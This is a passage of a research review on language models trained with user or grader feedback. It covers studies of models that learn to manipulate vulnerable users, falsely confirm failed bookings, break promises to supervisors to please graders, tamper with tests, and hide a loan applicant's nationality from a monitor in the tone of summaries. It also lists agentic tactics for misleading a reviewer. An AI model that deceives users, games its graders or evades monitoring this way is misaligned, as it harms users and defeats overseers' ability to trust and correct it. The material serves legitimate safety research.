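The direction of the 188.6% rise is more reliable than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, and Qwen trained with text feedback again ended at 4.79%. The untrained model's rate was 2.70% rather than 1.66%, however, so the rise was only 77.4%. The untrained model's instructions did not mention the audience, so the two starting rates should differ only by chance. Averaging them would give a rise of about 120%. Llama's apparent improvement is less reliable, since its starting rate was 5.86% in the repeat and training with text feedback lowered it only to 5.66%.

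### What the correlations can show

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance gains and harm in eight of ten cases, where each case pairs one model with one detector question. But each case has only two trained policies, which makes three points if the untrained model is included at zero gain and zero added harm.

Three such points tend to correlate when training raises both numbers. For Llama in sales, the gains are 0, 6.26 and 5.93, and the relative rises in misrepresentation are 0, 5.7% and 14.0%. The correlation is 0.78, even though the trained policy with the larger sales gain had the smaller rise in misrepresentation. Across the ten cases, the trained policy with the higher win rate had the higher flagged rate in five and the lower rate in four, and the two policies had the same flagged rate in one. A later figure in the same paper covers both audiences but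 includes only the cases in which both training methods raised both numbers, so it can't show whether the two usually rise together.

Testing each policy at ten or twenty points in training, over several runs, would provide better evidence.

These averages also don't show that false claims persuaded the audience. Llama's text-feedback policy gained 5.93 points in sales, while the share of its pitches flagged as misleading rose by 0.32 points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had won every customer and would otherwise have won none, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. By the same calculation, misleading posts could explain at most about two fifths of Qwen's gain on social media. Unless the detector missed many misleading messages, most of the gain in both cases came from something else, such as a livelier style.

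A tester could check whether a false claim was manipulation under the functional rule by deleting the word "silicone" from the pitch and asking the same 20 characters to choose again. If their choices stay the same, the invented material counts as a factual error rather than manipulation.

### Policies that single out vulnerable users

El and Zou's policies did not know who would read their messages, so they could learn only what appealed to most of the audience. A chatbot often knows something about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a policy does with that information. They used four settings:

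- In therapy talk, the user describes a problem such as gambling or violence and wants approval to continue.
- In booking assistance, the user asks for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always fails and the user cannot see the error.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political questions, the user's wording gives away their political views.

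Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B was the policy and also played most of the users, rating each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in action advice, where Llama was not realistic enough. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on both with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings levelled off.

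Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the policy had already been through safety training. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicines from her workplace, the trained policy called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory. When helping with bookings, the policy claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of the trip. It left out the risks when advising users on actions, and it agreed with extreme political views. Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

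At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, which the researchers considered unrealistic for therapy conversations. They therefore made only some users vulnerable, using background notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating nearly everyone else properly.

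Simple arithmetic explains how such a small minority can matter. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $g$ with a vulnerable user and lowers it by $l$ with anyone else. If the policy's information implies a probability $p$ that the user is vulnerable, the expected change is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

which is positive when $p > l/(g+l)$. If $g$ and $l$ are equal, $p$ must exceed one half. A policy that cannot tell users apart has a $p$ of 0.02, so harmful replies lower its reward. But if a phrase in the notes is a hundred times as common among vulnerable users, $p$ rises to about 0.67 for a user whose notes contain it. Harmful replies to that user now pay, and training favours a policy that responds to the phrase.

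The cue need not be related to vulnerability. In another experiment, half the users were vulnerable and, apart from this, differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue. The policy learned to target them faster than when the notes called them gullible. When the researchers removed all initial differences, the policy could learn about a user only from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

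In a post with the same title as the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. If one conversation in a thousand is with a vulnerable user, a million conversations provide a thousand examples. A share that looks negligible in a test of a few hundred simulated users may therefore be enough to train a targeted policy in a real product.

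The policy's written reasoning gave mixed evidence of intent. When the researchers gave it a hidden scratchpad after training, it sometimes wrote about exploiting a user's weaknesses, but more often wrote that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. When told that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die from taking methamphetamine, it concluded that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

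### Why the safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained policies on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scores often barely changed, and the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model. The benchmarks did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

If the policy harms all of the vulnerable 2% and nobody else, a tester has to read about 150 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Writing tests for users who might be vulnerable is more efficient. Readers of the post suggested adding descriptions of such users to the standard benchmarks, and one of the researchers expected this to produce much worse scores.

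The team also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety data into the training. Harm in therapy conversations hardly fell, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the trained model's benchmark scores improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

It worked somewhat better to use GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the policy trained on them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, but none was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter did not catch.

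In action advice, too, the filter missed much of the harm. In therapy talk and politics it worked well on individual conversations, yet the policy still became harmful. By the end of the therapy runs, the filter rejected nearly every conversation. Among the conversations that passed, the slightly harmful ones had earned better ratings than the harmless ones, and the researchers think the policy extrapolated from that difference. Removing every clearly harmful example may therefore not be enough if slightly harmful ones remain and are rated above the harmless ones.

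Some companies block certain uses. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, but it allowed them to train on sales and social media.

### Whether simulated audiences stand for people

El and Zou's original audience was an unrepresentative sample of the public. Its personas came from a set of character profiles, and the two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter former star from *Galaxy Quest*. The later audience had random combinations of age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence, with every value of each attribute equally likely, so it did not match a real population either.

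The trained policies also won more often than their starting models with this audience, and the average gain was at least as large as with the original audience. Harms rose less consistently, with 13 of the 20 flagged rates increasing, compared with 18 for the original audience. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the type of harm and on how researchers describe the audience.

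Human participants also saw pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as its 55.9% with the simulated audience.

This is good evidence that the policy had learned something that appeals to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the strength of that evidence, because the calculation treats all 925 answers as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. Each pair received about 19 answers, so if answers to the same pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + 18\rho$. Assuming that repeated answers from the same person add no further correlation, the result stays significant at the 5% level if $\rho$ is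 below about 0.15.

The test covered one model, one training method and one task, and it measured only which pitches people preferred. It therefore doesn't show whether people would have noticed the invented claims, or still preferred the pitches after learning about them. Participants did not spend money on their choices, whereas Akbulut and colleagues gave people real stakes in their study of manipulation. El and Zou suggest that real users might curb false claims by drawing on outside knowledge and penalising fabrication.

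Some claims require a simulation to match the public more closely than others. Predicting how training will affect messages to a whole market requires simulated customers whose average preferences resemble those of real ones. The finding about vulnerable users requires less because, as Williams and colleagues argue, it matters even if only a small minority of real people reward harmful replies. But they wrote the prompts that made their simulated users exploitable, so their experiments can't show how common such people are. In their action advice experiments, they also made harmful choices turn out well for the user in the short term, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

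A later paper, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), reports that users with no access to the training process can deliberately insert information into a model just by rating its outputs, and that this information then reaches all the model's users. The paper also cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback. This supports the concern that biased ratings can distort a deployed model, but the paper does not test whether simulated users give the same ratings as real ones.

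A simulated audience may be more realistic than a human one when the shopper is an AI. El and Zou point out that people may increasingly let AI assistants shop for them. A seller's model would then have to persuade another model, much as it did in training.

Anyone using a simulated audience to predict human behaviour should compare its choices with people's choices on the same pairs of messages. Similar averages are not enough, because people and models may both prefer the trained policy's message 56% of the time and still disagree about most individual pairs. The comparison should include messages from late in training, since the simulated audience may match people on ordinary messages but diverge from them as the policy exploits the audience's preferences. It should also include pairs that differ only in one planted false claim, shown with and without the source, to see whether people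 penalise the falsehood more than the models do.

### Checking the detector

El and Zou's disinformation detector flags a message if it contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. It would flag a correct figure that the policy learned elsewhere and miss an invented quotation with no numbers in it. The populism detector is given a list of charged phrases but isn't told to check whether the candidate's biography already used them. The misrepresentation detector checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive business conduct, not whether the pitch itself contains false claims.

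El and Zou had people check 20 messages for each question, ten positive and ten negative. By their count, the detector missed two of the ten cases of misrepresentation and four of the ten cases of unsafe encouragement, and raised no false alarms on either. For populism, it caught all ten cases but wrongly flagged two of the ten negatives.

Ten honest messages are too few to measure a detector's false-alarm rate when misleading messages are rare. If the detector flags none of the ten, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Suppose 2% of pitches are misleading and the detector catches 80% of those. If it also flags 2% of the honest pitches, more than half of its flags will be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 honest messages with no false alarms.

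False alarms could create an apparent rise if training changes the style of the messages in a way that sets off the detector more often. A steady false-alarm rate wouldn't create a rise by itself, because it would affect messages from before and after training alike. Williams and colleagues found a related weakness in the model that scored their conversations for harm. In milder cases, such as overeating, it rated encouragement as harmful only when its input also included a note calling the user gullible. This exaggerates the difference between vulnerable users and others, and a tester can measure the distortion by swapping the notes while keeping the replies the same.

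So few messages are flagged that people can check them all. For Qwen's social media posts, they would read about 17 from before training and 49 from after, mixed together and unlabeled, along with the source articles. They should also check a random sample of unflagged posts, because the detector may have missed false claims that contain no numbers.

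## Testing whether a model follows its grader's wishes

The policy that advertised a silicone watch case may have learned only that naming a material helps a pitch, or it may have learned a more general habit of working out what its grader likes and supplying it. If the grader changes, only a policy with the general habit will adapt.

A language model that does what its grader rewards can be indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend, because the outputs of both look right whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a game-playing program that earned reward for collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right, which looks the same as seeking the coin as long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. To tell the two kinds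 of language model apart, an investigator needs a case in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and metagaming

The general habit is called reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research apply the term to a model's beliefs about any grader, whether a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in everyday use.

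A model can hack its reward without seeking it. For example, a coding model may habitually mark every difficult test as skipped, with no internal representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model, in turn, may never hack if its graders reward honest work.

The cases are clearest when the model writes down its reasons. One version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

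*Metagaming* is reasoning about oversight that goes outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model that has to file a safety report is metagaming if it reasons about whether the report is part of a test and what the testers want to see. If the model then ignores its conclusion, it isn't reward-seeking. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if the scenario describes the grader.

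A test result applies only to the kind of task tested, because a model may do any of these things in one setting and not in another. For example, it might reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary chat.

### Telling the model what the grader wants

The simplest test for reward-seeking is to state the grader's wishes in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python tasks. They told the models that a grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and they swapped the preferences in half of the runs. They also had to tell the models to think about these preferences, because otherwise the models often ignored them.

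A capable model may treat such a prompt as a test of its loyalties. In one transcript, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that had been through safety training, generated reasoning about whether the stated preference was a trap. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the model's code leaned toward the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding a one-line prefix that encouraged the model to think about the evaluation reversed the direction, to 9 and 5 points away from the grader, so the measurement is not much use for comparing models.

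### Planting opposite beliefs

The alternative is to change what the model believes before the test begins, so that the prompt contains no conflict to notice. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* does this by training a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. Højmark and colleagues used it in a contrastive form, with two copies of the same model and opposite claims:

1. They described a world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and another in which people who use coding assistants prefer for-loops (a longer way to do the same thing).
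2. A language model broke each description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, style guides and academic papers.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader wanted loops and the users wanted comprehensions.
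5. Both copies wrote code for the same tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party prefers. They include no examples of an AI model acting on those preferences, because the copies could imitate the behaviour in such examples regardless of which party preferred it.

The test includes an opposing party because of a failure in early experiments, which planted only one preference at a time. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, which would make serving the users indistinguishable from serving the grader. Giving users the opposite preference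 prevents that inference.

The measure is a subtraction, which the researchers call the *grader gap* in a shorter post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026):

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that learned that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. Some invented rates show how to read the result:

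| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 85% | 25% | +60 points |
| Follows the users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Follows its own taste | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Never recalls the documents | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Any preference the model already has for comprehensions cancels out, because both copies share it. But the last two rows look identical, so a gap of zero may mean only that the planting failed.

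Raw gaps also shrink near the ends of the scale, because a copy that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can't use them much more often. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. The gap between 60% and 50% then becomes 0.41, while the gap between 95% and 85% becomes 1.21, although both are ten points.

### What changed during o3's training

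Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model from the o3 family. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because models have little reason to favor it. With three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

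Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps among those three parties changed much less. This suggests that the model became more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever authority its documents described.

The grader's advantage clearly grew in every comparison on short Python tasks, but on a set of standard programming exercises the estimated probability that it had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the opposing party. On coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users had probably fallen. The gap in one control comparison, between users and European law, probably also grew slightly.

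These probabilities also don't account for chance in the fine-tuning, only in the answers each copy writes, and the researchers trained just one copy per setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most six points. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the rates could have differed more with fully independent sets.

### Promises that depend on the grader

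Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers wrote new documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

The test asks the model to complete a programming task with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

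| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader wanted and went against the leadership in both conditions, including the one where the leadership asked for a promise to be broken.

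The documents did not create the dishonesty measured by the 87% figure, since the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of them. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level with both versions of the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both versions push models toward honesty simply by discussing it so much.

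One transcript from the late checkpoint shows the conflict clearly, though the researchers selected it for its clarity. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise, and concluded, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It still made the promise, then broke it by editing the file.

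The scenario closely resembles those in the documents, which makes it a favourable test. But the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second task, where the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

No one knows in advance whom an o3 checkpoint is trying to please, so the o3 results can't show whether the method works. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues made three models with known aims. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the transcripts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove the instruction and present the aim as its own. For each aim, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rewritten transcripts.

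On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. The model that aimed to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users. On three other sets of tasks, the model that aimed to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. gpt-oss-120b had leaned further toward the grader before it was trained to please users, so the change was in the right direction even where the final reading was wrong. These results suggest that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at telling from one reading whom the model aims to please.

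A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply, which is consistent with that model's larger increase.

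The planted documents did not cover editing tests, yet the models that had learned to edit tests also became more responsive to a grader's preferences in Python, so the change in them was broader than one trick. The cause is less certain, because the experiment had no comparison model that went through the same reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was impossible. The o3 results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning may also widen the gap, so cheating may explain only part of the increase.

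### Reading a model's reasoning and activations

An investigator can also look for reward-seeking without planting any beliefs. The easiest way is to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42%, so in some transcripts they acted this way without writing about it. These rates come from a model rater that Højmark and colleagues describe as noisy.

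The chain of thought was also a poor guide to change during training. Explicit reasoning about pleasing the grader stayed roughly flat from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the grader gap grew. Metagaming did increase, and it makes transcripts harder to interpret. A model may write pages of competing guesses about what a test is for, and a reader can't tell which guess, if any, decided its answer.

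*Activation monitors* examine a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, rather than what the model writes. They look for patterns that accompany some idea, such as being graded. Anthropic has used such tools on its own models and published the results in system cards, the reports released with a model.

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers both methods. Early in training, versions of the model wrote about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and shaped their answers to match. A monitor also found signs of *grader awareness* in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading, which someone reading only the text would have missed.

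In the card for Claude Fable 5, also from 2026, Anthropic reports using *linear probes*, simple formulas that classify activations. It found that the model represented easily exploited training tasks differently from others, and that this difference grew over training. Anthropic then suppressed the pattern associated with graders while the model worked, a technique called *steering*. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the pattern had been helping it to earn reward. The changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misbehaviour.

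Grader awareness is weaker evidence than a grader gap, because a model may recognize that it is being graded without changing its behavior. Højmark and colleagues point out that the system cards don't directly measure reward-seeking. Steering comes closer to doing so, because it changes the model's representation of the grader and tests the effect. However, it shows only that the representation affects behavior, not whether the model would follow the grader's wishes over its developers'.

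The choice of test also depends on the investigator's access to the model. Reading the reasoning requires the original chain of thought, which companies often hide from outsiders. A monitor requires access to the network's internals, and the contrastive method requires permission to fine-tune the model. An outside investigator who can only send prompts has to use the least reliable method, stating the grader's wishes in the prompt.

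### Whether planted beliefs behave like real ones

The scenario in which OpenAI's chief executive issues orders about quotation marks is absurd, and a model might realize it is made up. A model might also more readily believe that a code grader cares about style than that the leadership does, which would inflate the grader gap.

Højmark and colleagues have a good reply to this objection for comparisons over time. They used the same documents for every checkpoint, so a constant difference in plausibility can't explain a rising gap. A growing difference in plausibility could explain it, but when they asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism out of 20, scores fell by similar small amounts for every party. They also used model raters to search about 80,000 outputs for doubts about the planted facts. The search, which could detect only doubts that a model wrote down,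 found one output in which the model suggested that its information about the grader might be a red herring.

A more serious problem is that when the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the planted facts during a task, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. In one published example, the late checkpoint used single quotes because it recalled that the grader liked them, and never mentioned that the leadership preferred double quotes. If a model doesn't recall both preferences, it isn't choosing between them. The style results are therefore better evidence that the grader's wishes influence the model than that it knowingly puts them above its developers' wishes. The transcript about the broken promise is better evidence of a knowing choice, because the model mentioned both.

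The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often than the early one. The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still appeared to grow. But on the ten tasks they had added to their original four, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, so the correction rests on very little data. It is also unclear whether they should correct for recall at all, since thinking more readily about what graders want may be part of seeking reward.

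When the researchers used the simpler method of stating the conflict in the prompt, they got a different result, with the late checkpoint appearing no more reward-seeking than the early one, and often less. They trust the planted-belief method partly because its results match their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, which would be circular if it were their only reason. But they also found that the late checkpoint follows instructions in prompts less well in general, which would shrink its gap in the prompt-based test however reward-seeking it was. The checks on models with known aims also support the planted-belief method, and don't depend on that expectation.

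The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If a developer reports a grader gap of zero as proof that a model is safe, an investigator should check whether the fine-tuned copies could state the planted preferences when asked, and whether the same documents produced a gap in a model known to please its grader.

### Whether the results apply to released models

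OpenAI did not release the o3 checkpoints in this form. They come from one run of one family of models, and they had no safety training. These experiments can't rule out that safety training would have reduced their reward-seeking.

Safety training might also have done less than it appeared to. If a model tries to please its graders, and the graders in safety training reward honesty, it can learn to be honest whenever it believes a grader is checking. Its scores would then improve without any change in its goals. The late checkpoint illustrates this possibility, since it mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty.

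There is some direct evidence about released models. The original gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points before anyone trained it to cheat. Kimi K2.5's gap was only 2 points, so a large gap is not inevitable, although OpenAI's grader and leadership may have little influence on another company's model.

The grader in all of these documents was a system that scores code, not a language model that judges essays. To test a policy from RLAIF, investigators would have to write documents about its judge. For the museum policy, one version might describe a judge that rewards catalogue numbers and curators who find them distracting, and the other would reverse these preferences. A difference in how often the answers include catalogue numbers would show that the policy responds to the judge's preferences. Checking whether the numbers are real would show whether the policy would also deceive the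 judge, which reward-seeking alone does not imply.

### Pleasing the grader as an end or as a means

A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, for instance because a model that scores badly gets retrained. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave this distinction out of their definition because both kinds of model follow the grader's wishes while a grader is present and would produce the same gap.

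Once no grader can affect it, a model that wants approval for its own sake may keep looking for someone to approve of it, but a model that sought approval to protect another goal no longer has a reason to behave well.

The contrastive method might be extended to test whether a model values approval in itself or as a means to avoid retraining. Both copies of the model would learn that the grader rewards honesty, but one would also learn that its scores no longer influence training. If that copy broke its promises much more often, the model had probably sought approval to avoid retraining. If both copies behaved alike, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might value approval in itself or might not have believed that the scores had stopped mattering.

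## How answering a question differs from acting as an agent

The o3 checkpoint broke its promise to a supervisor by editing a file. A model that can only write an answer could have made the same promise, but would have had no way to break it. Most of the policies in the earlier experiments only wrote one answer, which the judge then scored. This is *tool-like use*. In *agentic use*, the model takes many steps, such as running programs, changing files and sending messages, and some of those steps may change what the judge later sees.

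### One repair, done both ways

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program charges for delivery on orders of exactly £50 because it checks whether the total is greater than 50 instead of at least 50. A language model has to fix the bug, and a second model reviews the fix. The first model is rewarded if the reviewer approves.

In tool-like use, the model receives the faulty file and returns a new version with a covering note. Suppose it tidies the code, leaves the comparison unchanged, and writes in the note that every test passes, although it ran no tests. Everything the model did to win approval is in the text, so an investigator can delete that sentence and give the same file to the reviewer again. If the reviewer no longer approves, the sentence was manipulation under the functional rule.

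In agentic use, the model works inside the project. It can open and change files, run tests and write the report that the reviewer reads, which gives it more ways to win approval without repairing the fault:

- It can shape the evidence by writing ten tests with orders of £20 and £80, all of which the faulty program passes.
- It can write a selective report, which correctly states that ten out of ten tests passed but leaves out that none of them used £50.
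- It can prepare the ground by adding an early line to the project's guidelines that exact boundary amounts are out of scope. The reviewer then consults the guidelines at the end.
- It can put pressure on other agents, for example by pressing a separate testing agent that found the fault to keep quiet.

The selective report contains no false claims, so checking for them would find nothing wrong. It can still count as manipulation because the choice of tests hides the fault. Showing the reviewer a failed test at £50 would reveal whether its approval depended on not seeing the fault.

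Finding out which action changed the verdict is harder with an agent. Deleting one sentence from a note leaves the rest as it was, but removing step 3 from a run of 40 steps may change everything the agent does afterwards. The investigator has to restore the project to its state before that step, substitute a harmless action and let the agent carry on. The investigator has to repeat this many times, because the agent may continue differently each time. About 80 continuations with the original step and 80 with the substitute are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in approval from 80% to 60% at the 5% significance level.

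Agents do, however, leave a fuller record. A reviewer can use a log of every command to check whether the model ran the tests it reports, which a covering note can't show. Another easy safeguard in this example is for the reviewer to run its own test at £50 from a file the agent can't change.

### Agents that interfere with their tests

Evaluators have often caught agents interfering with the checks on their work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. METR found that the models showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

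*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that require a sequence of tool operations and offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with a function that evaluates the model's work. The benchmark presents tasks individually or in chains, with longer chains standing in for longer stretches of work. Comparing a model's results on individual and chained tasks helps distinguish the effect of longer work from the effect of having tools at all.

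*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore find no explicit rationale in 28% of episodes, and might accept the model's justification in some of the others.

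In METR's examples, models tampered with scoring programs. A program cannot be persuaded, so this is reward hacking rather than manipulation. The same tampering would mislead a model reviewer that relied on the program's result, but these tests do not measure how often reviewers would notice.

### Rewarding each step without waiting for the outcome

Writing easy tests pays off only because the repair later passes them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that breaks this link. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ that maximises the reward for that step plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

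$$\text{Ordinary training:} \quad r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:} \quad r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the last step, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The first formula leaves out any discount on later rewards. The overseer gives its estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

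Some invented scores for the delivery repair show the difference:

| Tests the model writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, even though the overseer scored them lower, because it credits the choice of tests with the total reward. MONA favours the thorough tests because it credits that choice with only the overseer's score. If the overseer could not tell the two apart and gave both 0.9, ordinary training would favour the easy tests by 0.4 and MONA would favour neither. MONA would teach the policy to write easy tests only if the overseer preferred them.

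Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the programming environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then a solution. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem, and the solution's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the policy learned to write simple tests and poor solutions that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA policy but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. This pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

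The loan environment tested whether a policy would pass hidden information to itself. The policy first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

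The ordinary policy scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's warned of extremely low disposable income. When the researchers swapped nationalities on other applications, the ordinary policy's score fell sharply, but the MONA policy's did not. The MONA policy also scored close to the best possible without using nationality.

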